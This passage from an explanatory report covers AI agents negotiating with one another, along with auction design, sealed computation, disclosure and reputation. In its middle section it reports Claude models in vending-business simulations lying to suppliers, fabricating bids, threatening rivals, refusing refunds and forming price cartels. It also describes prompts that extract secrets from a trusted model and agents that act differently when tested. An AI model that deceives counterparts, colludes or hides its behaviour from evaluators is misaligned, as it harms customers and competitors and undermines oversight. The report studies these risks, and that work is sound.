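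The attacks in the tests were also easier to resist than a determined opponent's would be. CONVERSE supplied the goals of the attacks in advance, and some researchers built both the benchmark and the firewalls. The provider's agent could adjust its wording during a conversation, but unlike the opponent in Wang and colleagues' bargaining games, it did not practise over many attempts. An opponent that practised against the firewalls might learn which false values the assistant believes, or which requests get through in a legitimate field.

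### Train the model to resist

Wang and colleagues fixed their agents by adding lessons to their instructions, without changing the models. A developer can instead train a model to withstand hostile agents. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, and the training had side effects.

The evidence comes mainly from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, finding suppliers and negotiating with them by email. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run rival businesses. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that in the Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds.

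Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the next model, explains that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 behaved better but ran a worse business. Anthropic says the model was easier to scam and less able to negotiate good deals with other agents. At the highest effort setting, it ended the year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the lower "high" setting, it ended with $5,787, compared with $7,971 for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model did much worse than the previous Opus and Sonnet models.

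Anthropic removed the training for resistance and the business training at the same time, so the comparison can't show which of them made the model dishonest, and the models may have differed in other ways. The business training is a plausible cause, since a model that learns to maximise profit may find that lying to suppliers increases it. Anderson mentions only the training for resistance in his main text, but gives both causes in a footnote.

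The footnote also says the bad behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which is nearly right. Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind, but the model still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors.

Cartels can also form without any hostile pressure. In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, three to eight Claude agents sold goods, and each tried to maximise its own profit. All had the same costs. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

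The deceptive tactics returned in later models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

Claude Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of its behaviour, and reports better resistance to prompt injection. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that does well on general safety tests will bargain honestly.

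These results don't show whether Anthropic had brought back some form of the earlier training or whether more capable models found the tactics by themselves. When it released Opus 4.8, the company said it was working on training that would improve the model's business skills while keeping it ethical.

Anderson doubts that it would be enough to have another model watch for lies during training and penalise them. If lying still earns high rewards, training could teach the model to tell subtler lies that go undetected. He also warns that a model trained to resist other agents may become more resistant to changes in its current goal, which could make it harder for people to correct.

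However, bargaining well doesn't seem to require lying to suppliers. In Vending-Bench Arena, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices and refunding every customer who asked, though it too joined price cartels.

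## Can market rules remove the gain from probing?

A principal can make its own agent's limits harder to infer, and a marketplace can change the rules of trade so that knowing a counterpart's limit is less useful.

### Why a second-price auction rewards honesty

In a sealed second-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 60 to a buyer, whose agent could bid 50, 60 or 70. The table shows the buyer's gain.

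| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 50 | Gain from bidding 60 | Gain from bidding 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 55 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 65 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

No other bid can leave the agent better off than bidding its true value of 60. Its bid affects whether it wins, but the price it pays depends only on its rivals' bids. It would bid 60 even if it knew every other bid, so it gains nothing by probing its rivals. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, an agent that learned the highest rival bid was 45 could win with 46 and keep 14.

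Buyers can use the same rule to choose a supplier. If three wholesalers quote 37, 44 and 52, the buyer chooses the first and pays it 44. Each wholesaler's agent then does best by quoting its true floor. But the rule doesn't prevent collusion. If the second wholesaler agrees to stay out, the first gets 52.

The *revelation principle* extends this idea to other rules. If each party plays its best strategy given what the others do, then whatever the rules are, a designer can get the same outcome from new rules that ask the parties for their private information. Under the new rules, honesty is each party's best strategy as long as the others are honest.

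The designer does this by building the parties' strategies into the rules. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. The auctioneer could instead ask for their values and charge the winner half of what it reported. A bidder with a value of 60 that reports *r* wins with probability *r*/100 and pays *r*/2, so its average gain is (*r*/100) × (60 − *r*/2), which is largest when *r* is 60. The bidder has no reason to understate its value because the rules already halve the value it reports.

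The principle assumes that whoever collects the reports uses them only as the rules allow.

### When the seller remembers the bids

Honest bidding may no longer be best if the seller can use this week's bids to set next week's minimum price. Suppose an agent values each week's item at 60 and faces one rival that always bids 20. If the agent bids 60 in the first week, it pays 20 and gains 40. The seller then sets a minimum price of 59 for the second week, so the agent gains only 1 that week, for a total of 41.

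If the agent bids 30 in the first week, it still wins at 20. If the seller treats that bid as the agent's true value, it sets the next minimum at 29, and the agent's total gain is 71. The ratchet effect has returned, so the agent again has a reason to hide its true value, though it risks losing the first item if a new rival bids 40.

The seller can restore honest bidding by promising to set each bidder's minimum price using only other bidders' past bids. A bidder's own bid then can't directly raise the price it faces later. This protection fails if the seller breaks the promise. A bidder can also exploit the rule by placing low bids from a second account to bring down the minimum price for its first account.

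### When the auctioneer can cheat

Even in a single sale, the winner of a second-price auction has to trust the auctioneer. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) gives the example of a bidder who offers $100, wins and has to pay $99. The runner-up may have bid $99, or it may have bid $70 and the auctioneer invented the $99 bid. If bidders communicate only with the auctioneer, the winner can't tell which happened. One auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

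Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't profit by breaking the rules in a way that always leaves an innocent explanation for what each bidder sees. They proved that an auction that earns the seller as much as possible can have only two of the three properties in this table.

| Auction | Takes one round | Honest bidding is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed first-price | Yes | No | Yes |
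| Sealed second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. The auctioneer could probe that bidder by inventing rival bids, but each fake bid might make the bidder quit and leave the item unsold. If the auctioneer has set the best minimum price, this risk outweighs the gain. The auctioneer also learns less for next time, because if the last rival drops out at 45, the winner has revealed only that it would pay at least 45.

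Ascending auctions take time, but this matters less for agents than for people because agents can complete many rounds quickly. Some advertising auctions, however, must finish within milliseconds. The basic proof also assumes that bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution, and that only the winner pays.

Platforms that connect one buyer with one seller can cheat too. In another of Akbarpour and Li's examples, a middleman asks the seller for a price, quotes the buyer a higher one and keeps the difference.

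### Why two-sided bargaining is harder

In the auctions so far, only one side had limits to hide. When a buyer and a seller both have private limits, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no rules can ensure a trade in exactly those cases where the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Their theorem applies when all of these conditions hold:

- **Private, independent limits.** Each party knows only its own limit, which reveals nothing about the other's.
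- **Overlapping ranges.** A deal might or might not benefit both sides. If every buyer would pay at least $2.00 for rice and every seller would take $1.00, a fixed price of $1.50 would always work.
- **Self-interest.** Each party says whatever serves it best, so the rules have to make honesty worthwhile.
- **Voluntary participation.** A party that knows its own limit can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part.
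- **No subsidy.** Nobody outside the deal adds money to it.

A subsidy would solve the problem, but it would be expensive. A sponsor could charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither party's report would affect its own price, so both could safely be honest. If the value were $0.80 and the cost $0.40, the sponsor would have to add $0.40, which is the entire gain from the trade.

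The theorem also assumes that the parties judge a deal by its average gain in money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that efficient trade is possible if the parties dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. These effects are more likely to matter for large purchases, such as a house, than for small ones.

### How much trade the hidden limits cost

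Suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, both sides submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, they choose:

buyer's bid = (2/3)v + 1/12

seller's asking price = (2/3)c + 1/4

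The bid reaches the asking price only if the buyer's value *v* exceeds the seller's cost *c* by at least 1/4. With a value of 0.80 and a cost of 0.40, the buyer bids 0.617, the seller asks 0.517 and they trade at 0.567. If the value is 0.60 instead, the bid falls to 0.483 and there is no deal, even though a trade would create a gain of 0.20.

To find the average loss, let *d* be the gain *v* − *c*. For positive values, its probability density is 1 − *d*, so the greatest possible average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or 32/192. The average gain in equilibrium is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 27/192. The parties therefore get 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84%. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones.

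Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules do better on average in this case. By the revelation principle, a program could ask both sides for their true limits and arrange a trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. But it would have to turn down a deal worth 0.20, and the parties would have to accept that decision. If they expected to keep bargaining afterwards, they would again have a reason to misstate their limits.

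Agents can also still gain from probing in the sealed-price game. If the buyer's agent with a value of 0.80 learned that the seller was about to ask 0.517, it could bid exactly that price and save 0.05. Agents in two-sided bargaining therefore have some incentive to hide their own limits and look for the other side's.

### Fixed prices

A fixed price removes this incentive but loses more trades. In the same example, suppose a marketplace sets the price at 0.50 and each side can only accept or refuse. Nothing either agent says can change the price, so neither gains by knowing the other's limit. They trade when the value is above 0.50 and the cost is below it, which captures 75% of the possible gain, about 9 percentage points less than the best bargaining rule.

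The marketplace must not base the price on the same parties' earlier answers, or they will again have a reason to refuse good deals.

Requiring a single price for all customers would protect buyers as a group but also make many of them pay more. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra that compared the best single price with prices tailored to each customer by machine learning. Tailored prices raised expected profit by 19% and reduced consumers' total surplus by 23%, yet more than 60% of consumers got a lower price.

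### Making probes expensive

Marketplaces that allow haggling can still make each probe cost something. They can make every offer binding, so that an agent that tests a high price may have to pay it. Or they can require a deposit, which an agent loses if it withdraws from a deal.

The seven-question search for a seller's floor raises the buyer's average gain from 25 to 49.6. If each question is an offer, the buyer's agent withdraws from about 2.5 accepted offers on average before it completes the best deal. To remove the gain from searching, the deposit would need to be about 10, because losing it at each withdrawal would cost the buyer about 25, slightly more than the 24.6 the search adds.

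The agent could avoid losing deposits by starting with low offers and raising them, because it forfeits nothing when an offer is refused. A small fee for every offer would discourage this too, but honest hagglers would also pay it. Deposits also penalise honest principals who review a deal and reject it.

A minimum order size makes test purchases more expensive. Suppose a shop plans to buy 1,000 bags of rice and tests a price that is $0.13 per bag above the lowest the wholesaler would accept. If the shop can buy a single bag, the test costs it $0.13 more than necessary. If the minimum order is 100 bags, the test costs it $13 more. The rule also shuts out customers who need only ten bags.

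A *periodic batch auction* slows probing. It collects sealed orders for a set time, such as an hour, and fills them together at one price. With hourly batches, an agent that submits one order per batch needs seven hours for a seven-step search, and the price it sees reflects many traders' orders. Each trader also has less influence on the price in a large market. Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams showed in 1994 that traders in such auctions misstate their limits less as their number grows. Batches suit interchangeable goods such as rice better than a particular used bicycle, which may have only one buyer.

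Marketplaces can charge for information as well as for offers. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that buyers' agents make small payments for individual facts about a product, such as its materials or audited sales figures. A fee discourages idle questions, but according to the paper, the seller can still learn a lot about how to set prices from what the buyer's agent asks and when it walks away.

### Sealed computation

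Both agents can also submit their limits to a program instead of exchanging offers. The program returns only the agreed deal or "no deal", so neither side gets a series of answers to learn from. Several methods can keep the limits secret while the program runs.

Cryptographic protocols let the parties do the calculation together on scrambled inputs. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out who was richer without revealing their wealth. Two agents can compare price limits the same way, protected by mathematics rather than by a trusted intermediary. The method is far too slow for negotiations that need a language model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites systems that take five to eight minutes to produce a single token (a word or part of one) with a fairly small model.

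Secure hardware is much faster. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner can't read or alter. It can also issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running.

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose using such hardware to sell ideas. An inventor usually has to reveal an idea before an investor will pay for it, but the investor can then use it without paying. In their scheme, the inventor's agent reveals the idea to the investor's agent inside the secure hardware. If both agents accept a price, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything.

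In the model, the agents split the gain from trade equally, so an idea worth 100 to the investor and 40 to an inventor who keeps it would sell for 70. Agents can misjudge a deal, so the investor sets a spending cap and the inventor's agent can reject a payment that is too low.

The hardware isn't perfectly secure either, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among machines from several providers, none of which could read it alone. This protects an idea only up to a certain value. Above that value, the providers would gain more by colluding than they could expect to lose in penalties.

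### Using a model as the trusted third party

Some deals depend on more than numbers. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a language model could act as a neutral third party. For example, two research groups could let it read their confidential plans and tell them only whether they are working on the same problem.

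The parties would agree in advance on the model, its instructions and the answers it may give, such as "yes" or "no". The model must keep no information from one session to the next, and the parties must be able to verify that it is running as agreed. Even then, the protection would be weaker than cryptography's because nobody can prove how a language model will interpret every input. For a simple price comparison, ordinary code is better.

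Duddu and He built a working version with three small open models. Their tests show that secure hardware alone isn't enough, because the model can reveal a secret in its answer. Without further protection, hostile questions extracted sensitive text in 49 to 100% of cases. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and used a second model to check each answer for leaks and a third to rewrite any that failed. This cut the rate to between 0 and 4%.

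That remaining risk can add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of extracting a secret, 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of extracting it. Duddu and He also left out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as how long a computer takes to answer.

### What repeated runs reveal

Even a perfectly secure program reveals whatever its answer implies. Suppose the program sets the price halfway between the buyer's limit and the seller's. If the buyer's agent enters 61 and the program returns 49, the agent can work out that the seller entered 2 × 49 − 61 = 37. The buyer has to pay 49 this time, but knows the seller's floor for the next purchase.

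A program that outputs only whether a deal is possible reveals less per run, but the buyer's agent can still find the floor by binary search over repeated runs. Shumailov and colleagues require the model to retain nothing from each session, which makes this search harder to stop because the model can't recognise repeated comparisons. A separate counter could cap the number of runs for each item without storing anyone's limit. The program could also add noise to its answers and use differential privacy to track how much they reveal in total.

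Keeping the limits secret also doesn't make agents report them honestly. When a program sets the price halfway between two sealed limits, the agents are playing Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, so the buyer still gains by understating its limit and the seller by overstating its own.

Sealed computation is more useful against a dishonest auctioneer. If a verified program identifies the second-highest bid, the auctioneer can't inflate it afterwards. But the program can't detect a bid placed by the auctioneer's accomplice.

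### What verification can and cannot prove

Xie (July 2026) models a market in which the seller's pricing agent and the buyer's agent can prove things to each other. Xie uses the model to explain why two agents that follow the same fairness rule may still fail to trade.

Suppose the seller promises to leave the buyer 20% of an item's value, and the buyer's agent insists on at least 20%. The seller's agent estimates the value at 100 and asks for 80. The buyer's agent estimates it at 90 and will pay no more than 72. The deal fails although both agents have kept to their rules. A proof that the seller's software followed its rule wouldn't help, because the agents disagree about what the item is worth.

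Xie distinguishes several things a seller can prove: that its principal authorised the agent's pricing rule, that it used only permitted data, that the rule produced the price, and what its data suggested about the item's value. The seller can't prove that the estimate is right or that the rule is fair.

Proof that the seller followed a restrained pricing rule protects the buyer from a price set as close as possible to the buyer's limit. But verification can also help the seller take a larger share, because proof that the seller's data suggest a high value may persuade the buyer's agent to pay more.

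Reliable proof of restraint could also make both principals less defensive. In one numerical example, the seller cannot prove its restraint, so it keeps the freedom to charge high prices and the buyer demands at least 25% of the estimated value. When the seller can prove its restraint, it adopts a restrained rule and the buyer demands only 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29% before subtracting the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, and the model has not been tested against real transactions.

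In the model, sellers also have a reason not to probe with high prices. An offer above the buyer's cap damages future trade even if the buyer refuses it, provided the buyer can tell who made it. A seller that can return under a new name avoids this damage.

### What happens when agents know exact limits

In *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), Mete Erdogan and colleagues tested ten language models to study how much agents should know about one another. In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single sealed price. The market paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

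In one condition, agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. In another, they also knew the exact values and costs. The table shows the share of the possible gain that five of the models achieved when copies of the same model played every role.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
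| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with exact figures, nine of the ten in all. The market still paired buyers and sellers well enough that their trades could have captured over 99% of the possible gain, but bids were often below asking prices. Once they knew the exact figures, sellers asked for more above their costs with every model, and buyers offered less with every model but one. If a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 20, a bid of 30 and an asking price of 70 mean that no trade happens and neither side gains.

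In tests with four of the models, the researchers also gave exact figures to only one side. The sellers' share of the gains fell with all four models when only the buyers knew the figures, and rose when only the sellers knew them. An agent can therefore profit from learning the other side's limits, but when both sides know each other's limits, they may destroy much of the gain they are competing for.

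In one-to-one bargaining, the benefit of knowing a limit depended on who made the offer. When the seller made a single offer that the buyer could only accept or reject, knowing the buyer's exact limit increased the seller's gain with all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, this knowledge left the seller no better off with nine of the ten. Marketplaces can therefore reduce the value of a discovered limit by controlling who makes offers.

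These results come from small, artificial markets, with the models set to low reasoning effort. The main comparison is also with rankings, so it doesn't show that complete secrecy would be best.

### Giving the limits to a mediator

The same study tested an AI mediator as an alternative to direct bargaining. Two agents held different resources, and a third copy of the same model proposed a trade that would maximise their total gain. Each agent then privately accepted or rejected it.

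Given exact values, the mediator, which aimed for the best overall trade, came close to the greatest possible gain with all four models tested. But when the two agents bargained directly, each trying to get the most for itself, they did worse with exact values than with only rankings.

The mediator did worse than direct bargaining when it had only rankings or less information. The researchers also supplied the true values, so the experiment doesn't show how to get honest information from agents. In a real market, the agents would have to report their own values, and an agent might exaggerate to get a better proposal.

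### Changing which agents people choose

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, want mediators to step in earlier, when principals choose their agents. A principal may gain by choosing an agent that improves its bargaining position, even if the principals' combined choices leave everyone worse off.

In one example, two principals each choose between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. The second principal can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens its position. Without intervention, both choose the cheap model and the second adds the tool. Each gets a payoff of 3.90, for a total of 7.80. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, at 3.91 and 4.23, but each would then have a reason to change its choice.

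If the platform bans the tool, both principals still choose the cheap model, and their total rises to 8.47. The first gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85, which is slightly less than the second would get without the ban. A ban on tools for estimating counterparts' limits could work similarly, but a platform would need to know that a tool mostly shifts money from one side to the other, because one that also helps agents find good deals may be worth keeping.

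Madmon and Tennenholtz also analysed bargaining results for 13 older models. They calculated that restricting both sides to some of Google's Gemini models would raise the principals' combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models and rewarding principals who followed the advice would raise it by about 30%, and the rewards would total about 10% of the original combined payoff.

The first result depends on leaving out one particular Gemini model. If that model stays available, the principals may settle on an outcome worse than they would get with no restriction. A platform would therefore need good data on how the models bargain with one another, and would need to repeat the analysis as new models appeared. It would also need to resist favouring models it sells itself.

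## When do agents do better by revealing their limits?

An agent that answers no questions gives a prober little to work with, but it also misses deals that depend on the answers.

### What secrecy costs

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains why greater capability won't stop agents from losing deals that would suit both sides. A party that doesn't know its counterpart's limit has to weigh a better price against a higher risk of refusal, so even a perfect reasoner will sometimes ask for too much and lose the deal.

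Hidden limits can also lead to war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which one country proposes how to divide a disputed territory, and a second country accepts or fights. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The second country has an 80% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak, so it will accept 70 or more if strong and 30 or more if weak.

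The first country thinks the two cases are equally likely. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when the army is weak, and when the army is strong it ends up in a war that leaves it with 10 on average. Offering 30 therefore gets it 40 on average, whereas a safe offer of 70 would leave it with 30. So it offers 30, and half the time the two countries fight a war and lose 20 between them, when a different split would have prevented it.

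The strong country can't solve this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would say the same. It needs a way to prove its strength. It may also need a credible commitment from the other side, meaning a promise that side can't break or would be heavily penalized for breaking. *Multi-Agent Risks* suggests that AI systems could make some commitments that people can't. For example, a developer could build an agent that erases whatever it learned in a negotiation.

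### How silence can reveal a limit

Parties that can easily prove their limits may end up revealing them even if nobody requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as *unravelling*, in 1981.

Suppose wholesalers take one, two, three or four days to deliver rice, with a quarter of them at each speed. They can prove their speed with delivery records. A shop pays 100 for one-day delivery, 90 for two days, 80 for three and 70 for four. If it doesn't know a wholesaler's speed, it pays the average price for the wholesalers it might be dealing with.

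1. If nobody shows any records, every wholesaler gets 85. The one-day and two-day wholesalers can get more by proving their speed, so they do.
2. Shops now infer that a silent wholesaler needs three or four days, and pay it 75. The three-day wholesalers can get 80 by proving their speed, so they do too.
3. Only the four-day wholesalers are still silent. Shops work this out and pay them 70, as if they had shown their records.

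The argument fails if agents may have an innocent reason for staying silent. Suppose half the wholesalers at each speed keep no records. Some silent wholesalers are then fast, so shops pay silent ones about 82 on average. A three-day wholesaler that has records now does better by hiding them. An agent that cannot prove a fact therefore also faces less pressure than one that could prove it and refuses, as long as its counterpart knows that agents without proof are common.

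Disclosure can also be too expensive. If an audit of the records costs 25, even a one-day wholesaler would keep only 75 after paying for it, so every wholesaler stays silent and takes 85.

### Why price limits are different

Unravelling starts because a fast wholesaler gains by proving its speed. But a buyer that proves the highest price it will pay may gain nothing, because the seller can then charge that price.

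Being able to prove a price limit can make buyers worse off. Suppose 30% of buyers value an item at 10 and the rest value it at 4. A seller that can't tell them apart earns 4 per buyer by charging 4, but an average of only 3 by charging 10, so it charges everyone 4 and the high-value buyers gain 6 each.

Now suppose buyers can prove what the item is worth to them. The low-value buyers gain nothing either way, so they may as well show their proof. If they all do, the seller knows that a silent buyer has the high value and charges that buyer 10. Every sale still goes through, but no buyer gains anything. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses cases like this, in which the party that receives the information would use it to take all the surplus. It finds that the party with the evidence can be worse off in some equilibria than if it had none.

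An agent should therefore be much more willing to prove its delivery times than its reservation price. Before it reveals a price limit, it needs some assurance about how the counterpart will use it. In *Who Should Know What?*, most models wasted more of the possible gain when both sides knew each other's exact limits, perhaps because they lacked this assurance.

### Revealing only to a committed counterpart

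DiGiovanni and Clifton add a complication to the war example. The second country has a weak point in one of two places, and the first country doesn't know which. The first country would gain by attacking the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack either on a guess. Inspectors who come to check the strength of the second country's army will also find the weak point. The second country therefore refuses the inspection even though its army is strong, and the war goes ahead.

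They propose *conditional disclosure*, in which each party adopts a rule that determines what it will reveal and do, depending on the other party's rule. The second country's rule could be to admit inspectors only if the first country's rule commits it to a fair split and no attack. If the first country has any other rule, it learns nothing. A split of 75 to 25 in the strong country's favour would then leave both sides better off than the war, which gives them 70 and 10 on average.

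DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such rules, an equilibrium can achieve any efficient outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. The result covers the kind of two-sided bargaining for which Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that full efficiency is impossible when parties can misstate their limits. Here, each party instead discloses a limit that the other can verify.

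In the sealed-price game, a buyer with a value of 0.60 and a seller with a cost of 0.40 failed to trade. Suppose both agents instead follow the rule "reveal the limit and trade at the midpoint if the counterpart follows this rule; otherwise reveal nothing and don't trade". They trade at 0.50, and each gains 0.10. Neither can do better by switching to another rule, because the counterpart would then refuse to trade.

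### Agents that read each other's rules

This works only if each agent knows the other's rule before it acts. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed what happens when each player submits a computer program that can read the other's. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by replacing their own.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with these prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

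| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a negotiation, cooperating could mean revealing a limit and sharing the gain, and defecting could mean hiding one's own limit and exploiting the other's. If the agents can't see each other's programs, both defect, because each gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose they can, and both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise defect". They then cooperate and get 2 each. If one agent switches to any other program, the other defects, and the agent that switched gets at most 0.

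This program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the first copy behaves. Researchers have found two ways to avoid this.

The first uses proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without having identical code and that never cooperate with a defector. A simple version cooperates only if it can prove that its counterpart will. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a statement with this property does have a proof, which the programs then find.

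The second uses simulation. In a design by Caspar Oesterheld, a program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates its counterpart playing against it and copies the counterpart's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, after about 20 on average, and all the earlier ones copy it. Against this program, one that always defects gets 3 in 5% of games and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.15, compared with 2 for cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the program is easy to implement and works even when the counterpart's code is hard to interpret.

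### Can language models do this?

Language models can read short programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that used randomness. In a separate test, agents instructed to deceive put feints into their programs but didn't earn much more than their opponents.

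The rules can also be written in ordinary language. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each of nine players wrote down how it would decide whether to share a sum equally or keep it all. For each pair of players, Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and applied them. The strategy that shared only with strategies that would share with it came first, the one that always shared came second to last, and the one that always kept everything came last.

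In Glass's game, a neutral model carried out each strategy, so no player could publish one rule and follow another. In ordinary trade, a counterpart has no such guarantee. Secure hardware could prove which model and instructions an agent is running, but nobody can reliably predict what a language model will do from its weights and prompt.

Watching or testing an agent may not be enough either. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both agents can change what they do without changing what the other sees, transparency leaves the equilibrium outcomes of the original game unchanged. Tests before a deal have the same weakness if the agent can tell when it is being tested.

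DiGiovanni and Clifton identify two more obstacles. First, an agent's code may contain the secret it wants to reveal only on certain conditions. It would then need to keep its rules separate from its private data, or let copies of the agents inspect each other in a sealed environment. Second, developers would have to make sure their agents can read each other's commitments, and would need compatible ideas of a fair outcome.

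Commitments can also prevent deals. Suppose the two agents in the rice example each prove they will never accept less than 75 cents of the $1.00 surplus. No deal is then possible, even though both are telling the truth. *Multi-Agent Risks* warns of a "commitment race", in which each side hurries to bind itself first, and of credible threats that make extortion more effective.

### What identity and reputation would add

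If an agent can't prove what it will do, its record may be the best evidence others have. But Anthropic observes that agents currently enter a market with "no reputation to lose". *Multi-Agent Risks* cites a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues to give each agent a unique identifier, which would make reputation systems possible. Online marketplaces already depend on such systems when buyers and sellers don't know each other.

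With the payoffs above, a record could deter cheating. An agent that defects against a trusting counterpart gets 3 instead of 2, but if everyone who sees its record then defects against it, it loses 2 in every later deal. One later deal is enough to make cheating a bad choice, provided the agent values that deal nearly as much as the present one.

The deterrent disappears if the principal can give the agent a new identity for free, because the agent can then cheat a new counterpart each time and get 3 in every deal. A marketplace could charge for each identity. Over a long series of deals, any fee above 1 makes cheating and re-registering less profitable than cooperating under one name. Honest newcomers would also pay the fee, but only once. The marketplace could instead limit newcomers to small deals until they have a record.

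It also matters whether the record belongs to the agent or its principal. A developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so the agent's past behaviour may be a poor guide to its next deal. A record tied to the principal is harder to discard and would cover all the principal's agents, so a buyer couldn't use copies of one agent to pose as separate customers.

Reputation is more valuable if it is portable and follows the principal from one marketplace to another. The principal then has more to lose by cheating, and an honest one doesn't have to build a new reputation in each marketplace. But a portable record also links a person's dealings, which could reveal health problems, travel plans or money troubles that no single seller would have noticed. It also brings back the ratchet effect, because sellers can recognise returning buyers.

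Cryptography could reduce the loss of privacy. For example, an agent might prove, without identifying its principal, that the principal has completed 100 deals with no complaints. *Multi-Agent Risks* treats such privacy-preserving monitoring as an area for research. But if a seller can't link a buyer's visits, it can't detect repeated probing.

The case for verified identity is therefore stronger in large or repeated business deals, where cheating is expensive and the companies are often known anyway, than when a person buys a bag of rice.

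### Three agents with conflicting tasks

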